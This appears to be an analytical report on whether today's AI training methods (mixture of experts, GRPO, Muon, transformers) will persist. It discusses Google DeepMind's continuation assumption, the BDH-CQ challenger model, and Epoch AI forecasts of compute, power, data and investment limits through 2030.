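A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In the original 2017 transformer, every parameter in a feed-forward layer was used for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token, or about 4%. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model uses 49 billion of 1.6 trillion, or about 3%.

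*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL on language models, compares an ordinary model of 14 billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion but uses only 3 billion per token. The mixture-of-experts model needs less compute per token and has a higher capacity ceiling. But it needs more memory, because all the experts have to be available, and its router can collapse into using only a few of them. The choice of optimiser can make this worse, according to the title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026).

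Jacobs and colleagues proposed mixture of experts in 1991. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues published the modern form, which uses only a few experts at a time. They placed the experts between layers of an LSTM, and the component has stayed in use longer than that design.

### Next-token prediction

Predicting the next word was already a standard task for language models in 2016, but few researchers expected it to become the main way to train a general system. They usually trained a separate model for each task, such as translation, on examples of that task. In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT model learned to predict text and then needed only brief fine-tuning for each task. Its best-known rival, Google's BERT, learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides and was more popular for a year or two.

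Next-token prediction has since become the standard training objective for general-purpose models. DeepSeek-V4 is also trained to predict several tokens ahead, using the same method as its predecessor. The Qwen Team reports that when it gave a model larger tables of short word sequences, prediction error kept falling but benchmark scores levelled off, which is a reason not to judge changes by prediction error alone.

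### From PPO to GRPO

Policy-gradient methods, a family of RL algorithms that dates back to at least 1992, raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower that of actions that turned out worse. In 2017 Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how much an update can change the model. For a token in a language model, it maximises:

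min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

Here r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the result was than expected. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good token by more than 20% in one update does not increase the objective any further. PPO trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the expected result.

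GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, removes the second network. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the program compares their rewards:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DAPO, a 2025 successor, discards such problems and samples others.

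*What Broke & Why* also warns that mixture-of-experts models break standard GRPO. After an update, the router may send the same token to different experts than before, so r can jump for reasons mostly unrelated to what the model learned. GSPO, which Qwen researchers published in 2025, reduces the problem by computing r for the whole answer instead of each token.

DeepSeek-AI still uses GRPO in building DeepSeek-V4, to train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. To train the final model, it has that model write its own answers and moves the model's token probabilities towards those of the specialists. Developers have repeatedly changed the algorithm that applies policy gradients but kept the basic principle.

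### The record part by part

| Part | Around 2016–2018 | Open models of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing slopes | Backpropagation | Backpropagation | Almost none |
| Optimiser | Adam | Muon for most matrices, AdamW for the rest | Mostly replaced |
| Links between layers | Simple residual connections | Several streams, or a choice among earlier layers | Extended |
| Combining positions | LSTMs, then full attention | Compressed or selective attention, often with recurrent layers | Partly replaced |
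| Feed-forward layers | All parameters used for every token | Mixture of experts | Replaced by a 1991 idea in its 2017 form |
| Pretraining task | Next-token or missing-word prediction | Next-token prediction, sometimes several tokens ahead | Extended |
| RL | PPO | GRPO and its successors | Same principle, new algorithm |

The past therefore supports the claim better when methods are described broadly. Someone who predicted in 2017 that developers would still use gradient descent in 2026 was right, but would have been wrong to predict that they would still use Adam for everything, even though Adam scaled well for years. Shah and colleagues limit Google DeepMind's safety plan to abilities that foundation models acquire through gradient descent, so the plan relies on the most durable part of the training recipe.

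Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Kimi (2026) claims in its launch post for K3 that, with a new architecture and better training and data recipes, the model gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of compute as Kimi K2. The Qwen Team reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next roughly matches the company's previous flagship with about a ninth of the training compute. Better data may account for part of both gains.

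### The methods that disappeared

The table lists parts of today's systems, so it excludes methods that fell out of use. Because of this selection bias, it can't show how often methods last. A fair test would start with every method that looked promising around 2017 and count how many are still in use. Nobody has a complete list, but four well-known methods from that period have largely disappeared from the roles their supporters expected them to play.

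LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, looked scalable. Google moved its translation service to them in 2016. A year later, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found that error fell as a power law in the amount of training data in several fields, including language modelling and translation, where they used recurrent networks. The transformer, which made better use of long texts, replaced recurrent networks despite this scaling law.

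Generative adversarial networks (GANs) looked scalable too. A GAN trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. In 2018 Brock and colleagues trained GANs with two to four times as many parameters and eight times the batch size of earlier ones. The Inception score, a common measure of image quality, rose from about 52 to 166. But training eventually collapsed, and the researchers had to use versions saved before it did. In 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI got better images from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and are easier to train. A GAN with a billion parameters produced competitive images as late as 2023, so researchers may have abandoned the method before it reached its limit.

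There was much less evidence for the other two methods, and neither had been shown to improve steadily over a wide range of compute. Capsule networks, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton presented in 2017, use groups of neurons to represent the parts of an object and their positions. They did very well on handwritten digits but fell well behind the best convolutional networks on small colour photographs. Neural Turing machines, a 2014 DeepMind design, combined a network with a separate memory it could read and write. They learned to copy and sort short sequences, and a 2016 successor found routes on a map of the London Underground.

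Two of the four methods therefore looked scalable at the time, but both lost to rivals. These four cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they became famous partly for failing. But they show that a method with a good scaling curve can still lose to one that scales better or is easier to train. Both winners were also neural networks that learn by gradient descent, so the losses are evidence against the narrower forecasts but not against the broadest one.

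Parts of the designs that fell out of favor also survived. A neural Turing machine reads its memory by comparing a query with every slot and averaging the contents by similarity, which is very close to attention. Most layers of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3 return to recurrence, using the LSTM's idea of a fixed-size memory with learned gates.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known explanation of why some methods last is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He argued that general methods that exploit growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. In his account, building in such knowledge helps at first, but progress later stalls, and the breakthrough comes from scaling search and learning.

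His examples span several decades. In chess, a program that relied on deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how humans understand the game. Programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, convolutional networks replaced features that researchers had designed by hand.

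Sutton's bitter lesson fits capsule networks quite well, because they build in an assumption about how objects consist of parts. It is less useful for LSTMs and GANs. Both were general learning methods that improved with compute, so no one could have used the lesson in 2017 to predict that transformers and diffusion models would beat them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied in 2019 that Sutton's own examples still relied on human ingenuity, since people had designed the structure of convolutional networks.

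More compute also achieves little without a good way of searching. A Go position has roughly 250 legal moves, so an exhaustive search ten moves ahead would cover 250¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, positions. Ten times the compute would extend the search by less than half a move. AlphaGo Zero succeeded because its network learned which moves were worth examining. Training has the same problem on a larger scale. Trying random changes to billions of parameters would be hopeless, but backpropagation calculates a useful direction of change for all of them at once. Sutton's lesson therefore works best as an argument against hand-built knowledge, and it doesn't imply that compute will make up for a poor algorithm.

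### The wager on transformers

Machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language-processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one would, and Rush bet against it. As of early October 2026, the bet has less than three months to run.

Forecasters have disagreed about the wager's outcome. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market that simulates the wager, gave Frankle's side 56% in August 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But 19 forecasters on a nearly identical question, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), put the probability at 98% in October 2025. The Metaculus question omits the word "like", so it should, if anything, be harder to satisfy. The gap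 probably comes more from how few people took part and how they expected the question to be judged than from different views of the technology.

Hybrids make the judging difficult. A Manifold commenter cited Jamba, a 2024 model that mixes attention with recurrent layers. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3, about three-quarters of the layers that combine positions are not attention in the 2017 sense. Yet both models keep the transformer's structure, in which layers that combine positions alternate with feed-forward layers and residual connections bypass both. "Transformer-like" seems a fair description, so Frankle has the stronger case unless the judges read the term narrowly. The judges may also have trouble checking a model's architecture, because the models that lead most benchmarks come from laboratories that don't publish theirs.

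## How a new method displaces an old one

Researchers propose many replacements for parts of the training recipe, but few reach a frontier training run. *Multi-Branch Transformer* (Tong, 2026) describes a typical candidate, which splits the middle layers of a transformer into parallel branches and merges their outputs before the last layers. Tong tested models with 0.8 to 2.1 billion parameters, and the fitted curves suggest that a standard transformer needs up to 1.26 times as much compute to reach the same error.

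That saving would be worth a great deal on a model with a trillion parameters. But such a model is nearly 500 times as large as the biggest one Tong tested, and the advantage could shrink or grow as models get larger. The design would also have to run efficiently on existing chips, and someone would have to pay for a large run before knowing the result.

### Speed-ups that shrink

Research on optimisers shows how often a promising small-scale result fails to hold up. By 2025 researchers had published many optimisers that they claimed trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet almost every large developer still used AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers. They trained transformers with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of 20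 tokens per parameter.

Most of the work went into hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. For each optimiser, the researchers varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the error, and repeated this until nothing helped. They could only afford the full procedure on the smaller models, so they extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion parameters. To measure a speed-up, they fitted a curve to AdamW's error and read off how much data AdamW would need to match the challenger:

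speed-up = (data AdamW would need) / (data the challenger used)

Much of the advantage claimed for other optimizers over AdamW came from weak baselines. Several earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, adjusting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. No competing optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage of the best ones fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, with the most data, models trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on a set of benchmarks, while those trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

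The ranking also depended on the amount of training data and the stage of training. Muon was the best optimiser with little data per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it with eight times as much. Some optimisers also swapped places during training as the learning rate fell, so comparing unfinished runs can identify the wrong optimiser as best.

Muon later succeeded anyway, in models such as DeepSeek-V4, which is over a thousand times larger than the biggest model in the comparison. The most likely explanation is that the optimiser was fine but the rules for adjusting its settings to larger models were wrong. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon keeps a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters if developers reduce weight decay (which steadily shrinks the parameters) in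 proportion to the network's width. With the wrong rule, the speed-up quickly vanishes.

Some of the original researchers have since moved in the same direction. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) link the shrinking gains to standard weight decay and propose a fix that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant. With this fix, Muon needed about 20–30% less data on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. None of these experiments went far beyond a billion parameters, and large developers' adoption of Muon doesn't show how much they gained from it.

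The episode shows that any established method has an advantage, because a new one has to compete before anyone has worked out how to carry its settings from small models to large ones. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, point out that the existing rules for doing this were mainly developed for first-order optimisers, the family that includes Adam.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Other methods have the opposite problem, because their advantage is small in experiments that use little compute and grows as compute increases. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues came across this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) while trying to explain an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms had made the pretraining of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

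Gundlach and colleagues first undid the improvements in a small transformer one at a time, including newer activation functions and better ways of encoding a token's position. Most gave a gain of less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a combined gain of a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of almost 300 unexplained.

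They then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they fitted these curves to the remaining error, where C is training compute:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's curve is steeper, so the multiple of its compute C that an LSTM needs to match it grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute raises this multiple by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute to get within 3.4 of the floor and 29 times to get within 2.5. A transformer without the later improvements had almost the same slope as a modern one (−0.089), so those improvements mostly reduced the compute needed by a constant factor.

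The total gain over an LSTM is about 3,360-fold when extrapolated to a large 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations. Switching to transformers contributes a factor of 352, moving from Kaplan's advice on model size to Chinchilla's contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6.

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain, because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two slopes were 25% smaller, the total would be 485, and if it were 25% larger, the total would be 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues also found little published work on how to scale LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. Their LSTMs were trained with gradients that reached back only 32 tokens, which may have held them back. But Kaplan and colleagues had also found a growing advantage for transformers, so the direction of the result is more credible than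 its size.

If this is right, steady past progress is little help in predicting when the next big replacement will come. Mixture-of-experts transformers appear to become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, simply because developers train them with more compute, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of about two.

When a new method's advantage appears only at large scale, researchers without much compute may reject the best candidates. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large scales, and concludes that even if AI systems designing their own successors found much better algorithms, the full benefit would not come until developers had the compute to use them.

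### The hardware lottery

A method can need few arithmetic operations and still run slowly on existing chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had both backpropagation and convolutional networks, but ordinary processors were badly suited to running them. A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which involves many simple operations that could run in parallel. Ordinary processors worked through instructions largely in sequence and lost time moving numbers to and from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for uses such as video games, were much better at multiplying matrices, and researchers began training networks on them in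 the 2000s. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Chip makers have since optimised their products for matrix multiplication, which puts methods that rely on other operations at a disadvantage. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, so Sutton's lesson about built-in assumptions may not fully explain their failure. When Hooker wrote, a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and it was only worth making if it would stay in use for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore wait for a method to succeed before making a chip for it, even if the method can't succeed without one. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion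 models, which could lose to transformers because companies have tuned their hardware to transformers.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware, for example by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available. Hooker concedes that nobody can easily tell how a failed idea would have done on different hardware.

The LSTM comparison gives a partial answer in one case. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, so GPU speed did not directly affect the result, and the transformer still did better. GPUs may have affected it indirectly, though, since developers have spent years learning to tune transformers, partly because transformers run so well on GPUs.

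### Google DeepMind's case for continuation

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future, though their argument mainly covers the years up to 2030. They define the paradigm as scaling up compute and data, using learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. They also include the tools and agent software around a model in this definition.

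This definition is so broad that developers could abandon the transformer without falsifying the assumption, as long as the replacement also learned from large amounts of data and compute. The two alternatives that Shah and colleagues name, computer emulations of human brains and systems that make little use of learning, are much more remote.

They identify two ways the assumption could be wrong. Progress under the current paradigm might slow drastically before AI becomes capable of severe harm, or a new paradigm might replace it. Against the first possibility, they claim that compute, data and better algorithms drove past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates, and that this growth will continue to produce more capable systems. They make three further claims against the second.

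The current paradigm has a large first-mover advantage. Companies have planned and paid for infrastructure assuming that this paradigm will keep working, and the cost of training frontier systems rose about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. These investments would be hard to use as efficiently under a new paradigm. A new paradigm would also lack trained people, since universities and companies have been teaching the skills that the current one needs.

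This argument applies more strongly to the paradigm as a whole than to any one part of it. A new optimiser or architecture inherits most of the first mover's advantage if it runs on the same GPUs and the same engineers can understand it. LSTMs, for example, came before the transformer, but their head start did little to keep it from replacing them.

Shah and colleagues also argue that continued progress weakens the incentive to invest elsewhere. Research on an unproven paradigm is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and a successful alternative could make a company's existing data centres and expertise less valuable. But they add that if frontier training keeps getting exponentially more expensive, a paradigm that delivers similar improvements at lower cost becomes more attractive. They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment. That seems right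 for large companies, but a start-up that can't afford a frontier run has much less to lose from trying something different.

Their last claim is that no rival, mature or nascent, comes close to the current paradigm in promise or rate of progress. They admit that this isn't decisive, because there have been many paradigm shifts in the past and they can't know about everything in development. The results on scale weaken the claim further. If some methods only show their advantage with a lot of compute, we would expect to see no impressive small results even if a good rival existed.

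Shah and colleagues say that their safety plan would fail relatively gracefully if progress under the current paradigm stalled, because much of the research would lose its relevance but the danger it was meant to address would also recede. If a new paradigm took over instead, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to rethink their approach fundamentally.

However, a wall would make a shift more likely, because it would remove the main reason not to invest in alternatives. The graceful failure might therefore last only until someone found a replacement.

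### Merit and investment

A method can stay in use on merit, because it gets better results than equally well-tuned rivals from the same compute. It can also stay in use because of investment, as chips, software, skills and money accumulate around it. Most cases involve both. The transformer, for example, has a better scaling curve than the LSTM and a decade of engineering behind it.

Both make it more likely that advanced AI systems will contain today's methods. Why developers keep a method matters little to safety researchers who want their findings to stay relevant.

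Only the technical merits of today's methods, not the money invested in them, can support the strong claim that scaling them is enough. Suppose that present methods can't learn continually during use, and that advanced systems need to. Developers with billions of dollars' worth of GPUs would be reluctant to abandon these methods and would make many attempts to fix them, but their investment would not be evidence that any fix will work. A steep scaling curve at least shows that a method performs better with more compute. This is limited evidence, though, because a method can beat every known rival and still fall short of what an advanced system needs.

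Shah and colleagues' points about first movers and incentives therefore support the weak version. They would hold just as well if the current paradigm stalled in 2031.

### BDH-CQ, a current challenger

In August 2026 the AI company Pathway presented a new model. Its makers see it as a sign of a "post-transformer" era, according to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

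BDH-CQ has only 150 million parameters. It reads the examples one by one and updates a memory, S. It then works on the new grid in a separate internal workspace, H, which it revises repeatedly before giving an answer:

S_t = U(S_(t−1), D_t)

H_(r+1) = F(H_r, S_K)

D_t is example number t, S_K is the memory after all K examples, and U and F are learned functions. The model's parameters stay fixed while it solves a puzzle, and it does not write out intermediate reasoning.

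With up to two answers per puzzle, the model solved 118 of 400 public puzzles (29.5%) at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle. The cheapest comparable model, a low-effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 34.2% and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues report a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle, almost four times as high, for a standard setting that also solved 118. Co-authors from two other institutions reproduced the score, but without access to the model's parameters.

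The result shows that a small network can learn many new visual rules from examples without reasoning in words, but it is far from displacing existing methods. The best models reach 97–98% on the same test, at about $0.50–0.60 per puzzle, according to TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*. The cost comparison also favours BDH-CQ because Pathway trained it on puzzles of this type, while GPT-5.6 Luna is a general-purpose model that also has to write programs and answer questions.

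Its failures suggest that it often learns something narrower than the rule. When asked to sort bars by height, it was almost always right with up to five bars, but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. It could rotate a pattern and move it in all 72 tests, but it failed every test that required swapping two colours and moving the pattern. On another collection, ConceptARC, which was also among the sources of its training data, it solved only one or two of the three test grids in 52 of 160 tasks, although a solver that had found the correct rule should get all three.

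The most important question is how BDH-CQ scales, and very little evidence has been published. Engdahl and colleagues state that early experiments with 1 to 600 billion parameters confirm "Transformer-like scaling laws" in pretraining, but they don't show the scaling curves, and they keep the exact design and training recipe secret. If "Transformer-like" means the same slope, BDH-CQ would have at best a constant advantage over the Transformer, like most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured. To find out, researchers would have to train both designs on the same general data at several sizes, with equally careful tuning.

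BDH-CQ is a neural network that learns from many examples, and its makers designed the underlying architecture to run on GPUs. Even if it completely replaced current methods, that would not be a shift in Shah and colleagues' sense. The change would still matter for safety research, because there would be no written reasoning for monitoring methods to read.

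## Whether compute, data and money can keep growing

A method that scales well is useful only while someone can supply more compute and data, and pay for them. So when Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue, they also assume that power stations and chip factories can support the growth in compute.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is the most detailed public forecast of these limits. It estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which exceeded the compute used to train GPT-2 by a similar factor.

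### The four limits in the forecast

The researchers estimated separately how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030. They counted chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after the Nvidia chip that was then standard.

| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
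| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits training because each parameter update has to wait for the previous one, and updates take longer in models with more layers. This restricts how many updates fit in a run of fixed length. But this limit is at least 15 times the size of the forecast run, so the other limits matter sooner. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

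The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. The estimate assumes that chips will become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic will save another factor of two, and training runs will last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

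### Power and chips in 2026

The power forecast has held up well so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates that the computers at the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, could draw about 1.04 GW in November 2026. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in 2028. A 6 GW training run would still need several sites, or one much bigger than any on the list.

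According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate it would pass 6 GW around the end of 2028. But the sites on Epoch's list would raise the record only from 1.04 GW to 2.26 GW by mid-2028, which means doubling every 16 months or so. The list may be missing sites that could be running by then, since it includes a planned site only after construction has started, and the fastest builders go from empty land to a working data centre in under two years.

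Bigger sites usually take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but puts the build time for sites of more than a gigawatt at one to three years. It projected late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site, but the November 2026 ranking now projects 2028.

The electricity grid takes even longer to expand. In 2024, the wait to connect a new power plant in the United States was about five years, and new transmission lines took about ten. Some developers plan to avoid the grid. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are for AI campuses of several gigawatts with their own off-grid power, but many have not moved past the proposal stage.

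Chip supply is also close to the forecast. The 2024 study projected that the number of AI chips produced would grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of each chip by 44%, so the computing capacity added each year would be 1.9 to 2.9 times the previous year's. The actual figure since 2024 is about 2.5, according to Epoch AI. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

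However, according to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as new capacity is growing now. The largest run can grow faster than the total supply for a while if it uses a larger share of the chips or lasts longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they have some room to expand. But the 2024 study also assumed that a company could devote up to 80% of its AI capacity to one training run. A later article by Epoch AI found that training, experiments and running finished models each accounted for roughly a third of AI power demand.

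### Who pays

xAI plans to expand its newer site, Colossus 2, to a full size of about 1.5 GW, which Epoch AI estimates will cost $58 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, a 6 GW cluster would cost about $230 billion.

American investment in data centres, hardware and networking for computing reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from investors and lenders. Epoch AI concluded in a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

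This can't go on for long, though. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in compute hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. If total US investment grew that fast, it would rise from 1.4% to over 20% of today's GDP in three years. The US could afford that only if AI had already made its economy much larger. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still expects the trends to continue until 2030, and lists a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not.

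If spending stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year per dollar. A tenfold increase would then take almost six years, compared with 17 months at the recent rate. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, similarly predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so that progress comparable to that of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20–25 years.

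### How many tenfold increases remain

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the real record may already be higher. Starting from Grok 4, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 400 times larger, which is 2.6 tenfold increases. If compute grows by a factor g each year, this takes ln 400 / ln g years:

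| Growth per year | What has grown at this rate | Years from Grok 4 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | Largest training runs since 2020 | 3.7 | Spring 2029 |
| 3.3-fold | Computing capacity of the largest site | 5.0 | Summer 2030 |
| 2.5-fold | New AI computing capacity worldwide | 6.5 | Early 2032 |

The middle row is based on Epoch AI's finding that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. So the 2024 forecast is still plausible, but it leaves little room for delay unless the largest runs keep growing faster than the supply of chips.

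According to the pretraining law with its 2024 constants, increasing compute about 400-fold (2.6 tenfold increases) would remove about two-thirds of the error above the floor. If developers spent all the compute on pretraining and divided it optimally between model size and data, this error would fall from 0.047 to 0.016, and the total error from 1.864 to 1.833. By the same formula, the increase in compute from Chinchilla to Grok 4 reduced the error by 0.110, more than three times as much.

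This calculation extrapolates a formula fitted to models with up to 16 billion parameters to one with about 50 trillion, so the exact values are unreliable. No one knows how much a given fall in error would improve ability at that scale, either. But the calculation suggests that pretraining alone can reduce absolute error by less than it already has. Better algorithms would add to the gain. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements make training about three times as efficient every year, which over 3.7 years would be worth another 1.8 tenfold increases.

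### The supply of text

The optimal run in this calculation would also need about 670 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion once duplicates are removed, with a range from 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion if private data counts too. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion. Using all 500 trillion once would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, somewhat less than the forecast. Villalobos and colleagues, in a 2024 paper from the same institute, estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

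Pictures and video could roughly triple the supply of training data. The upper estimate of 20 quadrillion tokens is much less certain, because Epoch AI's example of how to reach it counts each picture or second of video as 100 tokens and assumes the model trains on all the data ten times. The researchers also doubt that pictures and video would improve reasoning much.

Developers can also have models write new training data. Epoch AI worked through a case where the new model gets ten times as much training compute as the model that writes its data. If the older model reasons step by step, using ten times as much compute per answer, its output might match the quality of a model trained with ten times the compute. Producing the data would then take about as much compute as training on it, so the total compute needed would double. That would be affordable, but in 2024 nobody had shown that the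 method worked for pretraining frontier models. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving or get worse.

The bigger change since 2024 has been the growth of RL. Genewein and colleagues observe that the later training stages have begun to match or overtake pretraining in compute, so a shrinking share of training depends on the supply of text. In RL, the model's own attempts are the data, so developers can get more data by using more compute. But they need sufficiently hard tasks and reliable checks, which are easier to produce for programming and mathematics than for work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

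It is less clear that RL can replace the missing text. *Slowdown After 2028* points to signs that RL may mostly bring out abilities the pretrained model already has, and chess experiments by Shen and colleagues partly support this. If so, a shortage of text would eventually slow RL as well. Genewein and colleagues think a lack of data may slow progress without stopping it. Progress seems most likely to continue in fields where a program can check the answers.

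### The price of RL and test-time compute

Developers pay for pretraining once and can spread the cost over all users, but they pay for test-time compute every time someone uses the model. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, argues that the shift towards RL will therefore make AI persistently expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his case and replies to it.

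Ord argues that RL helps mainly because it teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so developers benefit only if they also pay for more test-time compute. He also argues that RL itself gives poor returns. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL. Since the RL line was about half as steep, Ord concluded that matching the gain from test-time compute would take 10,000 times as much RL. He found later OpenAI models broadly consistent with this.

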